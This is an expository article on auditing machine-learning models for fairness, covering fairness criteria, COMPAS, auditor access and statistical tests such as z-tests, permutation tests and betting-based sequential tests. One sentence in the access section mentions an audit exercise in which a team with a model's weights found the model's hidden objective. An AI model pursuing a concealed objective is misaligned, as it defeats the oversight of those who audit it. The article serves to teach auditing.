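# Fairness audits of machine-learning models: statistical tests, new and synthetic data, training-data analysis and testing by outside users

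## How a fairness audit differs from an accuracy test

A fairness audit systematically examines whether a machine-learning model treats groups of people differently, and where any difference comes from. The groups are usually defined by a protected attribute, which is a characteristic covered by anti-discrimination law, such as race, sex, age or disability. The model may rank job applicants, select welfare claims for investigation, match faces against a police database or write text. Some companies and public bodies audit their own models, and others hire an outside firm. Regulators, journalists and academics also audit models without being asked. All of them use four kinds of evidence: statistical tests on records of past decisions, new or artificial test cases, the data the model learned from, and reports from outside users who test the system.

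Developers routinely test their models too, but for accuracy. The developer takes a set of examples with known outcomes, such as past loans that were or were not repaid, and sets a random portion aside. The model learns from the rest, then predicts the outcome of each loan that was set aside. Its accuracy is the share of those predictions that are correct. Testing on held-out loans keeps a model from scoring well merely by memorising its examples. Ferrara (2026) writes in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that for decades the field defined success by a single figure of this kind, often from a test set that never changed.

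An audit usually covers more than the model. *Checklist for AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell, 2023), written for the European Data Protection Board, distinguishes the trained model from the technical system around it and from the whole process that leads to a decision about someone. A very accurate model can still do harm when it is used in that process. Even for the model alone, a single average score leaves out a lot.

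An accuracy test does not show whose cases the model gets wrong. British police forces search for suspects by comparing an image, often from a security camera, with more than 19 million custody photographs. The National Physical Laboratory tested the search algorithm for the Home Office and measured how often it proposed a match for someone who was not in the database. Tom Quinn reported in December 2025 that the rate was 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for black subjects. If nine searches in ten concern white people and one concerns a black person, the average false match rate is about 0.6%, which sounds tolerable but is not the rate for either group. The Home Office told reporters that it had since bought a replacement with no statistically significant bias, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. Wilding and Boffey found in *UK police forces lobbied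 to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces had earlier lobbied to keep using the biased system because a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. Competition on accuracy does not necessarily close such gaps. Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the leading algorithms in the face-matching tests of the US standards institute NIST changed in 2026 while the demographic disparities persisted.

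A random held-out sample also has the same gaps as the data it came from. If 200 of 10,000 test cases belong to a minority group, and the model errs on half of those but on only a tenth of the others, overall error rises from 10% to 10.8%, which few developers would notice. A group that is missing from the data doesn't affect the measured error at all. In the loan example, the test set includes only people the bank lent to, so it contains no information about the applicants earlier loan officers turned away.

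An accuracy test also treats the label, the recorded outcome, as the truth, so a model that reproduces a skewed record scores well. Data on reoffending, for instance, record arrests rather than crimes. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik (2018) stress this problem in their survey of audit methods, *How to (partially) evaluate automated decision systems*.

### The confusion matrix and the fairness criteria

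An auditor starts with the confusion matrix, a table that sorts cases by predicted and actual outcome, to see where errors fall. For example, a bank might use a model to predict which borrowers will default, and refuse everyone it flags. The auditor has 2,000 past borrowers with known outcomes, 1,000 each from groups A and B.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, defaulted | 400 true positives (TP) | 100 false negatives (FN) |
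| Group A, repaid | 100 false positives (FP) | 400 true negatives (TN) |
| Group B, defaulted | 160 true positives (TP) | 40 false negatives (FN) |
| Group B, repaid | 40 false positives (FP) | 760 true negatives (TN) |

The model is right about 1,720 of the 2,000 people, an accuracy of 86%. From the same eight counts the auditor can compute, with N for the size of a group:

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
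|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (p): share who default | (TP + FN) / N | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / N | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Selection rate: share who get the loan | (TN + FN) / N | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| True positive rate (TPR): share of defaulters flagged | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate (FPR): share of repayers flagged | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Positive predictive value (PPV): share of flags that are right | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
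| The model's false discovery rate: share of flags that are wrong | FP / (TP + FP) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| False positive share: wrongly flagged people in the whole group | FP / N | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The selection rate always refers to the favourable decision. Here a flag is unfavourable, so the people who aren't flagged count as selected. For a hiring tool that flags promising candidates, the formula would be (TP + FP) / N. The last three false-positive measures are easy to mix up because they share a numerator and differ only in the denominator, which is the number of people who actually repay, the number the model flags, or the number in the whole group.

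A fairness criterion requires one or more of these quantities to be equal across groups. Demographic parity, or statistical parity, requires equal selection rates. The lending model fails it because 50% of group A get loans, compared with 80% of group B. The ratio of these rates is about 0.63, below the 0.8 threshold of the US four-fifths rule of thumb. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) raised two objections to demographic parity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. First, a bank could satisfy it by lending to creditworthy people in one group and carelessly chosen people in the other, as long as the percentages matched. Second, when the groups' base rates differ, even a model that makes no mistakes fails the criterion.

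Their alternative, equalized odds, requires both true positive rates and false positive rates to be equal across groups. A perfect model always passes. Hardt and colleagues also defined a weaker version, equal opportunity, which applies only to people whose outcome is good. In the lending case, those are the borrowers who repay. The model would give loans to 80% of them in group A and 95% in group B, so it fails both versions.

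Predictive parity requires equal positive predictive values across groups, which is equivalent to equal false discovery rates. The lending model passes because its flags are right four times in five in both groups. Calibration applies a similar idea to the score behind the flag. A score is calibrated across groups if, among people with the same score, the same proportion of each group defaults. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, notes that a calibrated score can still fail predictive parity at a particular cut-off. For example, suppose everyone above the cut-off has a score of 0.6 or 0.9, and these scores match the actual default rates in both groups. If two thirds of the flagged people in group A have the higher score but only one third in group B do, the flags are right 80% of the time in A and 70% in B.

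### Why the criteria conflict

It would be natural to ask the bank for a model that passes both predictive parity and equalized odds. Chouldechova showed that where base rates differ, this is in general impossible, and the proof takes a few lines of algebra. In a group of N people, the number of true positives is

TP = TPR × p × N.

Of everyone flagged, a fraction PPV is flagged rightly and 1 − PPV wrongly, so

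FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV.

The false positive rate is FP divided by the (1 − p) × N people for whom the outcome is not true. Substituting the first two lines gives

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR.

The false positive rate is 0.5/0.5 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and 0.2/0.8 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B. Only the first factor differs between the groups. It is four times as large for group A, so group A's false positive rate is also four times as large. The calculation doesn't depend on how the model works or on whether anyone meant to discriminate. With such a difference in the first factor alone, the false positive rates can be equal only in the trivial cases where the model never flags anyone wrongly or never flags anyone rightly.

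One way to equalise the false positive rates here is to let group B's rise to 0.20 while keeping its true positive rate at 0.80. The model would then satisfy equalized odds, but the bank would refuse 160 creditworthy people in group B instead of 40, half of the model's flags in that group would be wrong, and overall accuracy would drop to 80%. An auditor is unlikely to recommend that. The better remedy is a model that predicts more accurately for group A, which may require information the bank does not have.

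A similar conflict arises when a model gives scores instead of yes-or-no flags. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that three conditions can all hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly. The first condition is calibration within each group, so that a score of 0.3 means a 30% chance of turning out positive. The second is that people who turn out positive have the same average score, x, in both groups, and the third is that people who turn out negative have the same average score, y, in both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, p, so p × x + (1 − p) × y = p. If the base rates differ, this equation holds for both groups only when x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction. The paper also shows that the three conditions can approximately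 hold only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

### COMPAS and the choice of a criterion

Both papers responded to a public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores American criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their later arrests, counting a score of 5 or more as a flag. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, the tool had flagged 805 of 1,795 black defendants (45%) and 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23%). An accuracy test would barely have shown this disparity, since accuracy calculated from the same tables was 64% for black defendants and 67% for white defendants.

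Northpointe, the developer, denied that COMPAS was biased and said it satisfied predictive parity. By ProPublica's own counts it very nearly did, since 63% of flagged black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended. Both sides' calculations were correct. The base rates in the data were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, and when base rates differ that much, a tool with equal predictive values must have unequal error rates. The identity also gives a rough estimate of how much of the gap in false positive rates was unavoidable. If COMPAS had had its overall predictive value (61%) and overall true positive rate (63%) in both groups, its false positive rates would still have been about 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The rest of the gap comes mainly from COMPAS flagging 72% of black reoffenders but only 52% of white ones.

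*ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the base rates were too high because an error in how ProPublica assembled its two-year data had left too many reoffenders in the sample. Correcting the error lowered the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2% and changed the predictive values. The false positive and false negative rates barely changed, because each is calculated among people with the same outcome and so depends little on the proportion of reoffenders in the sample.

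Each side could give a reason for its criterion. Suppose courts keep flagged defendants in custody for ten extra months. Chouldechova's analysis implies that black defendants who would not reoffend would then serve, on average, about two months more than white defendants who would not reoffend. This figure is ten months multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. The extra time harms people who did nothing further to deserve it. On the other side, Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a judge who knows that the same score means different things for different groups has an incentive to treat people with equal scores differently by race.

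Mathematics alone cannot determine which fairness criterion to use, so an auditor has to choose one and defend the choice, based mostly on how the decision affects people. Demographic parity is a reasonable demand in hiring or admissions, where the law may require something like it, but Chouldechova considers it hard to justify for predicting crime. Where the main harm is an unwarranted investigation, a measure of false positives makes more sense. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how Amsterdam chose the false positive share for its welfare model on such grounds. The city's *Fairness Handbook* includes a decision tree for choosing a criterion, which starts from the groups at risk and the harms they might suffer. The choice also depends on the quality of the labels. Equalized odds, predictive parity and calibration all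 treat the recorded outcome as true, so a skewed record distorts them as it distorts accuracy, while demographic parity does not use the recorded outcome.

There is a good case for choosing the performance measure before seeing the results, since Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik warn that a carefully chosen measure can hide bias. Reporting several measures is another safeguard, and it may be necessary in face recognition. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) describes research in which no single metric could reliably assess demographic bias.

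All the criteria above depend only on the predictions, the outcomes and the group labels. Hardt and colleagues pointed out that even a well-justified criterion of this type cannot distinguish between two models that match on all of these, even if one relies on a legitimate feature and the other on a proxy, meaning a feature that carries information about the protected attribute. An auditor needs other evidence to find out where a gap comes from, and whether they can gather it depends on their access.

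### What the auditor can get hold of

Four forms of access are common, and they open up different kinds of evidence.

| Access | Tests on past decisions | New, altered or synthetic cases | Training-data analysis | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision records | Yes | No | No | No |
| Queries only | No, unless the auditor also has records | Yes | No | Yes, if they can reach the system |
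| Model and training data | Yes, on cases the auditor can rerun | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the auditor can host the model |
| Code run by the audited party | Yes, as totals | Only if the party runs them | Yes, as totals | No |

Decision records are logs of what the model decided and about whom. They were all ProPublica had from the tool it studied. It used Florida's open-records law to obtain scores for all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014, then matched them to court records by name and date of birth. In a random check of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong. Records show real decisions about real people, which no constructed test can do. But they contain only the cases that arose, and without outcomes an auditor can calculate selection rates but not error rates. Often the outcome is known for only some of the people, because a bank, for example, never learns whether an applicant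 it refused would have repaid.

With query access, often called black-box access, the auditor submits inputs and sees the outputs. This allows paired tests, in which two versions of a case differ only in a cue to a protected attribute. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every audit should have at least query access, mainly because it provides evidence about the actual model, whereas the same training data or code can produce many models that behave differently. Queries also work before a system goes into use, and they reveal little of the company's technology. The results are faithful to the system's behaviour in practice only if the company or public body being audited answers the auditor with the same model it uses on the public, so Cen and Alur's claim that they are guaranteed to be faithful seems too strong. *Audits Need Access, Data, and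 Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites several studies in which a dishonest party could manipulate an audit.

How much an auditor learns from each query depends on which model output they can see. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) distinguishes auditors who see only the yes-or-no decision from those who see the score behind it, or the raw number (the logit) from which the model computes the score. A score gives more detail per query, but equality of scores is only a stand-in for equality of decisions, because two groups can have the same average score and quite different proportions above the cut-off.

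An auditor who has the model and its training data can run almost any check, including rerunning decisions, altering inputs without limit, looking for proxies and examining how the labels were produced. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent two years trying to get the training data, model file and code of a system that scored welfare recipients in Rotterdam. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Bucknall, Chan and colleagues (2024) argue that this deeper access permits far more scrutiny than queries do, and that auditors should always state which kind they had. An exercise outside fairness, mentioned in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute*, gives their view some support. A team with a model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective, while a team limited to queries did not. Training data without the model is much weaker evidence. It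 can suggest where a problem might lie, such as when a group hardly appears in it, but as Cen and Alur point out, it cannot establish how the finished model behaves.

Privacy law often blocks the fullest access because the data describe identifiable people. Amsterdam gave Lighthouse Reports its welfare model and documentation, but European data protection rules barred the city from sharing applicants' records. The two sides agreed on what Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* calls a remote access regime, in which the journalists wrote the tests and city officials ran them on the real data. The city sent back confusion matrices for eight demographic splits at three stages of the project, before and after it had adjusted the model to reduce bias. The journalists could compute every measure defined above from these totals, but they could not verify the inputs. They had to trust that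 the numbers were genuine, though they saw no sign of tampering, and the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results, including the original division into training and test data. For sensitive material at leading AI companies, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends a secure environment in which auditors run the tests themselves but cannot take the underlying data away.

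## Statistical tests for a gap between groups

A tool that gives every applicant the same chance will still select slightly different shares of two groups, as two people who each toss a coin 100 times rarely get the same number of heads. An auditor with a log of past decisions therefore has to find out both how large the gap is and how easily chance could have produced it, because size alone doesn't show whether a gap, large or small, is due to chance.

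### The impact ratio and the z-test

The impact ratio measures size. It is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If group A has the higher rate, s_A, and group B the lower rate, s_B, then

impact ratio = s_B / s_A.

The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, counts a ratio below 0.8 between two groups' selection rates as evidence of adverse impact. People confuse this ratio with the difference between the rates. For example, *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) describes the rule as a limit of 0.2 on the difference. Selection rates of 10% and 5% are within that limit, because they differ by only 0.05, but their ratio is 0.5, which is below the four-fifths threshold.

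The usual check for chance is the two-sample pooled z-test. If the tool selects x_A of n_A people in group A and x_B of n_B in group B, the auditor first computes the pooled selection rate, s, and then z:

s = (x_A + x_B) / (n_A + n_B)

z = (s_A − s_B) / √( s(1 − s)(1/n_A + 1/n_B) )

The denominator is the standard error, the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce if both groups had the same underlying rate. By convention, auditors call a gap statistically significant when z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96, which happens about 5% of the time when the underlying rates are equal. The p-value, calculated from z, is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the underlying rates are equal.

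Suppose a hiring tool selects 50 of 100 men and 39 of 100 women. The pooled rate is 89/200 = 0.445, the standard error is √(0.445 × 0.555 × 0.02) = 0.070, and z is 0.11/0.070, or about 1.6. The table compares this result with two larger audits.

| Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | z | p-value | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 39 of 100 | 0.78 | 1.6 | 0.12 | −0.03 to 0.25 |
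| 500 of 1,000 | 390 of 1,000 | 0.78 | 4.9 | below 0.000001 | 0.07 to 0.15 |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,800 of 10,000 | 0.96 | 2.8 | 0.005 | 0.01 to 0.03 |

With 100 people in each group, the tool fails the four-fifths rule, but the gap could easily be due to chance. With the same rates and 1,000 people in each group, chance is no longer a plausible explanation. With 10,000 in each group, the auditor can be fairly sure there is a gap, but it is only two percentage points. Under the stricter definition of adverse impact, which requires both a ratio below 0.8 and a significant result, only the result with 1,000 in each group counts as adverse impact.

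An audit that reports only the impact ratio or only a significance test can mislead in either direction. The four-fifths rule on its own raises many false alarms in small samples. If a tool selects men and women with the same 50% probability, and 100 of each apply, the impact ratio will fall below 0.8 roughly 12% of the time. If the probability is 10% for both, that happens more than half the time. A significance test on its own often misses real gaps in small samples. If the true rates are 50% and 39%, an auditor with 100 people per group has only about a 35% chance of a significant result, and needs about 320 per group to raise that chance to 80%. A company with few records can therefore pass a significance test with a tool that would fail it at a company with more records.

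Even the audit with 1,000 in each group leaves some doubt about whether the true impact ratio is below 0.8, although the evidence that women have a lower rate is overwhelming. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio, meaning the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 0.71 to 0.86.

### Gaps in error rates

The same reasoning applies to error rates, except that fewer people count. For the false positive rates in the lending example above, only the 500 borrowers in group A and the 800 in group B who repaid matter. With false positive rates f_A and f_B among m_A and m_B repayers, the 95% interval for the gap is

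(f_A − f_B) ± 1.96 × √( f_A(1 − f_A)/m_A + f_B(1 − f_B)/m_B ).

The rates were 0.20 and 0.05, so the interval runs from 0.11 to 0.19.

Some measures have no such simple formula. One is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person who has the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Auditors often use a permutation test for these measures. The auditor computes the real gap, then randomly shuffles the group labels among the records and recomputes the gap, thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffled gaps at least as large as the real one.

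DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, showed how this can go wrong. A plain shuffle tests whether the groups are alike in every respect, including their base rates, but the auditor only wants to know whether the model's error rates are equal. In a hypothetical example, 400 of 1,000 borrowers in group A and 7,200 of 9,000 in group B repay, and the model has the same false positive rate (the share of repayers it wrongly flags as defaulters) for both groups. After a shuffle, the smaller group contains about 760 repayers instead of 400, so its false positive rate varies less than it would in real samples. The shuffled gaps are therefore too small, which makes an ordinary gap look unusual. A test designed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time would do so about 14% of the time in this example.

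An auditor can fix this by dividing each gap, whether from the real or the shuffled data, by its own estimated standard error, which statisticians call studentizing. DiCiccio and colleagues prove that the studentized test is valid for the AUC in large samples. It also limits the risk of naming the wrong group as disadvantaged. They add that open-source fairness packages had included permutation tests that were invalid for their stated purpose, so an auditor should check which version of the test a package runs.

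In *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026) propose a method that requires no shuffling. The auditor picks a hypothetical gap and finds the most even set of weights on the records that would produce exactly that gap. If even those weights are very lopsided, the gap is implausible and the confidence interval excludes it. In 2,000 simulated audits in each of several settings, the method's 95% intervals contained the true values 93.7% to 95.5% of the time, compared with 89.4% to 93.3% for the bootstrap, a common method that resamples the records many times. A faster variant finished a simulation with ten groups and 4,000 records in about two seconds, while the bootstrap took 50 minutes. However, with ten groups and 2,000 records, the variant's intervals contained the true values only 91% of the time.

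Tang and colleagues' application to COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, is less convincing. They report that its positive predictive value was higher for black than for white defendants, with a 95% interval of 0.018 to 0.058 for the gap. But the 2,174 records they list are only the flagged black defendants, and the interval is as wide as it would be if the white figure were exact, though that figure is based on only 854 flagged defendants. By ProPublica's counts, 1,369 of the 2,174 and 505 of the 854 reoffended. An interval that allows for chance in both groups runs from just below zero to 0.077, so the gap narrowly misses statistical significance.

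### Allowing a tolerance

Almost no system has a gap of exactly zero, so with enough data, a test for any difference will flag almost every system. Many auditors therefore set a tolerance, such as five percentage points, and test whether the gap exceeds it. They subtract the tolerance from the measured gap before dividing by the standard error. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, a measured gap of 0.11 gives (0.11 − 0.05)/0.022, or 2.7, which is above the cut-off of 1.64 for a one-sided test. With 100 of each, the same gap gives about 0.9, which is below the cut-off.

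To clear a tool, an auditor needs an interval that lies entirely within the tolerance. The audit with 10,000 in each group provides one, since its interval ends at 0.03. The audit with 100 in each group supports neither verdict, so its result should be "undecided". Some procedures don't allow that result. Tang and colleagues, for instance, issue a certificate of fairness whenever a test for a zero gap fails to reach significance. Under that rule, a company can improve its chances of getting a certificate by supplying very little data.

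### Small subgroups

Small samples are hard to avoid when auditors look at intersections, such as black women over 45. The z-test relies on an approximation that breaks down when counts are low. Ferrara and colleagues count the people selected and not selected, inside the group and outside it. If all four counts are at least 30, they use a large-sample test much like the z-test. If any count is lower, they switch to a Bayesian test:

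1. Start from a flat prior, which treats every combination of the four underlying probabilities as equally likely.
2. Update it with the four counts.
3. Draw many random sets of probabilities from the updated distribution and compute the difference in selection rates for each.
4. Take the range that holds the middle 95% of these differences, and report a disparity if zero lies outside it.

They also worked out how extreme a result must be to count as evidence. If a model refuses 30% of people overall, it must refuse at least 6 people in a group of 10 before the test detects a disadvantage. If it refuses 50% overall, it must refuse at least 9 of the 10. If it refuses 90% overall, the test cannot detect a disadvantage in a group smaller than 35, even if the model refuses every member. An audit of a highly selective employer may therefore be unable to detect discrimination against a small group.

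Ferrara and colleagues compared this approach with a fixed limit of 0.1 on the difference in selection rates, using COMPAS and census data about income. They split each dataset at random into training and test portions 20 times. For one small COMPAS group, the difference exceeded the fixed limit in about half the splits, but the interval always included zero. For one large group in the census data, the difference stayed within 0.1 but was statistically significant. The gap in the census data is real, though a sensible tolerance might allow it.

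### Many groups at once

The COMPAS data have six racial categories, three age bands and two sexes. An auditor who tests each category, each pair of categories and each three-way combination runs 83 tests. If the tool treated everyone alike, testing at the 5% level would flag about four groups on average. With just 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of tests. It makes any false alarm unlikely but misses many real gaps. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction accepts some false alarms and limits their expected share among the groups that the auditor flags. Statisticians call this share the false discovery rate, and it has nothing to do with the model's false discovery rate, which concerns wrongly flagged people. The procedure has four steps:

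1. Run all m tests and sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the p-value in position k the threshold k/m × 0.05.
3. Find the last position at which the p-value is at or below its threshold.
4. Flag the group in that position and every group above it.

With ten groups it might go like this:

| Position | p-value | Threshold | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes |
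| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | No |
| 7 | 0.090 | 0.035 | No |
| 8 | 0.220 | 0.040 | No |
| 9 | 0.470 | 0.045 | No |
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.050 | No |

The p-value in position 4 misses its threshold, but the auditor still flags that group because the p-value in position 5 meets its threshold. The auditor would flag six groups without a correction and only two with the Bonferroni correction.

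Tang and colleagues used the procedure on COMPAS with a tolerance of 0.01. It singled out black men under 25, whose positive predictive value exceeded that of white defendants by more than the tolerance. This means that COMPAS's flags on young black men were right more often, which is hardly evidence that it flagged them too readily. They also prove that the procedure limits false alarms when the groups do not overlap. Intersectional audits rarely meet this condition, because a young black man also belongs to the groups "black men" and "under 25".

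No correction works unless the auditor counts every test. Someone who tries ten fairness measures and publishes the most flattering has run ten tests.

### Testing as decisions arrive

Many systems are used on new cases every day, and an auditor who finds serious unfairness in March shouldn't have to wait until December to report it. But ordinary tests don't allow early stopping, because each additional test adds another chance of a false alarm. If an auditor tests five monthly batches separately at the 5% significance level, a fair system has a 23% chance of being flagged as unfair at least once.

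Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, in *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023), solved this problem with an imaginary gambler who suspects the system of being unfair. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1. In each round the auditor receives two of the model's outputs, one for a person from each group. Before seeing them, the gambler chooses a stake, λ, between −1 and 1. If Y_A and Y_B are the two outputs (1 for selected and 0 for not selected, or scores in between), the new wealth is

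K_t = K_(t−1) × (1 + λ_t × (Y_A − Y_B)).

With a stake of 0.2, wealth rises by 20% if the model selects only the person from group A, falls by 20% if it selects only the person from group B, and otherwise stays the same. If both groups have the same selection rate, gains and losses balance on average, whatever the stake. If group A has the higher rate, wealth grows over time with a positive stake of moderate size. The auditor declares the model unfair once wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable risk of a false alarm. For a 5% risk, the threshold is 20.

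If the system is fair, a gambler who starts with 1 and whose wealth can't fall below zero has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the chance were higher, a gambler who planned to quit at 20 would leave with more than 1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. This result, known as Ville's inequality, covers the whole history of the game, so the auditor may check after every round and stop at any time, for any reason.

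The stake affects only how quickly the auditor detects unfairness. For selection rates of 50% and 39%, a gambler who knew the best constant stake, 0.22, would typically need about 250 pairs of people to reach 20. For rates of 50% and 48%, a gambler who knew the best stake would need about 7,500 pairs. A real auditor doesn't know the best stake, so Chugg and colleagues start it at zero and adjust it after every round with a standard learning rule that keeps it between −0.5 and 0.5. To allow a tolerance, they split the starting money between two games, one for each direction of the gap, and subtract the tolerance from the difference in outputs. They can also reweight cases when the data over-represent some kinds of people.

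They tested the method on models trained on credit, census and health insurance data. All the models violated equal opportunity, with a gap of about 0.03 for the credit model and 0.06 for the insurance model. They also ran permutation tests on successive batches. When they tested every batch at the same level, the false alarm rate rose sharply. In a few cases this detected unfairness sooner than betting did, but only at false alarm rates above 50%. When they halved the permitted risk of a false alarm with every batch, the permutation tests stayed within the overall limit but usually took longer than betting. In another experiment they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 rounds. The gambler's wealth grew after the switch, and the false alarm rate stayed within its limit, while the permutation tests exceeded theirs even with the halving correction. The paper does not compare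 betting with other sequential tests.

The gambler's wealth is an example of an e-value, a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the system is fair. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) notes that e-values limit false alarms at any sample size, even when the sampling scheme is unknown. This is useful when human testers choose each new case based on earlier answers.

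A betting test can show that a system is unfair, but wealth that hovers around 1 doesn't show that the system is fair. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* describes a test that can reach either verdict. After each query, the auditor compares how well the data fit the best explanation with a gap above 0.05 and the best one with a gap of at most 0.05. The audit ends when one explanation fits sufficiently better than the other, or after 4,000 queries without a verdict. However, the authors claim no exact guarantee on the test's error rates.

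They ran each audit 20 times on models that predict income from census data. For a model with a selection-rate gap of 0.09 between men and women, an auditor who saw only yes-or-no decisions needed 2,349 queries on average. An auditor who saw scores needed 2,157, and one who saw the raw numbers behind the scores needed 708. For a model trained on a second census dataset, with a gap of 0.17, the averages were 191, 94 and 77. In two audits of equal opportunity on this second dataset, with true gaps of about 0.08, most runs ended without a verdict whichever of the three kinds of output the auditor saw.

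Stopping early also made the test less reliable. For the model with the 0.09 gap, the sequential test with yes-or-no decisions reached the right verdict in 75% of runs and no verdict in the other 25%, while a fixed sample of 4,000 was right every time. In the two equal-opportunity audits, the sequential test reached the right verdict in only 20% and 30% of runs, compared with 100% for the fixed test. But the comparison in those two audits favors the fixed test, which used all 3,362 available cases, the same cases used to calculate the correct answer.

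### Choosing which cases to query

An auditor who pays for each query can also save money by choosing which cases to test. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) do this in *Audit Me If You Can* for language models that score texts. They train small stand-in models that reproduce all the scores seen so far, and look for the one with the largest AUC gap between groups and the one with the smallest. The true gap probably lies between these two values. The auditor then queries the audited model on the texts where the two stand-ins disagree most, retrains the stand-ins, and repeats until the range is narrow enough.

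The first test used a hate-speech classifier that the researchers had deliberately biased. To estimate its AUC gap to within 0.02, their method needed 144 queries on average, while random sampling balanced across groups needed 5,956. On GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model that they used to guess people's occupations from biographies, the figures were 340 and 1,748. The reduction was smaller for estimates to within 0.05, where the method needed 80 queries instead of 452 for the hate-speech classifier, and 148 instead of 212 for GPT-4.1-mini. The 41-to-1 ratio for the hate-speech classifier at the 0.02 margin is uncertain, since the 95% interval for random sampling ran from 1,268 to 7,652 queries. The method reduces only the number of queries, so the auditor still needs a pool of texts with known groups and correct labels, which in these experiments held about 50,000 items.

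A company may object that so many well-chosen queries would let an auditor copy its model. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, address this by asking about several people at once, one from each group, and learning only which of them the model favours. On a linear model trained on COMPAS data, their estimate of the selection-rate gap was off by about 0.00002, compared with 0.00005 for an earlier active method. They also simulated an owner who falsified each answer with probability 0.4. By asking about many similar people and taking the most common answer, the auditor kept the error at 0.021, compared with 0.019 without falsification. This defence assumes that the owner falsifies fewer than half the answers and that the model treats similar people alike. Ajarra and Basu tested it only on simple models they had trained themselves,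 and a determined company with a complex model would be harder to audit.

Outcomes are often the expensive part of an audit for a lender, because someone has to lend money to refused applicants to learn whether they would have repaid. *Cost Efficient Fairness Audit Under Partial Feedback* (Das, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) assigns a small fee to each refused applicant whose details the auditor examines, and a large one to each who receives a loan and defaults. Its algorithm requests outcomes only from groups that still have too few. An obvious alternative is to lend to every refused applicant who comes along until all groups have enough outcomes. On standard datasets, the paper's methods cost around 50% less than the obvious alternatives.

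### The dispute over control variables

Even a large and certain gap does not explain why the tool selects one group less often. The audited party will often reply that the groups differ in qualifications and that the auditor should compare equally qualified people. To do this, the auditor can compute the gap at each level of a qualification and average the results, or include the qualification as a control variable in a regression.

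Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and 600 of the men and 300 of the women hold a professional certificate. The tool selects 60% of applicants with the certificate and 20% of those without, regardless of sex. It therefore selects 440 men and 320 women. The impact ratio is 0.73 and z is 5.5, so the tool shows clear adverse impact. But there is no gap among applicants with the certificate or among those without it. If the job requires the certificate, controlling for it explains the gap.

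Now suppose that the control is a senior grade within the company instead of a certificate, and that managers have promoted men more readily than equally able women. The numbers in the audit can be the same, and adjusting for grade again makes the gap disappear. But here the adjustment conceals the discrimination that determined who got the senior grade. The tool may also put women at a disadvantage within that grade. If women had to be better than men to reach it, senior women are on average more able than senior men, so equal selection rates give women a lower chance than men of the same ability.

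No statistical test can distinguish these two situations using only the selection data, so the auditor has to find out how the control variable got its values.

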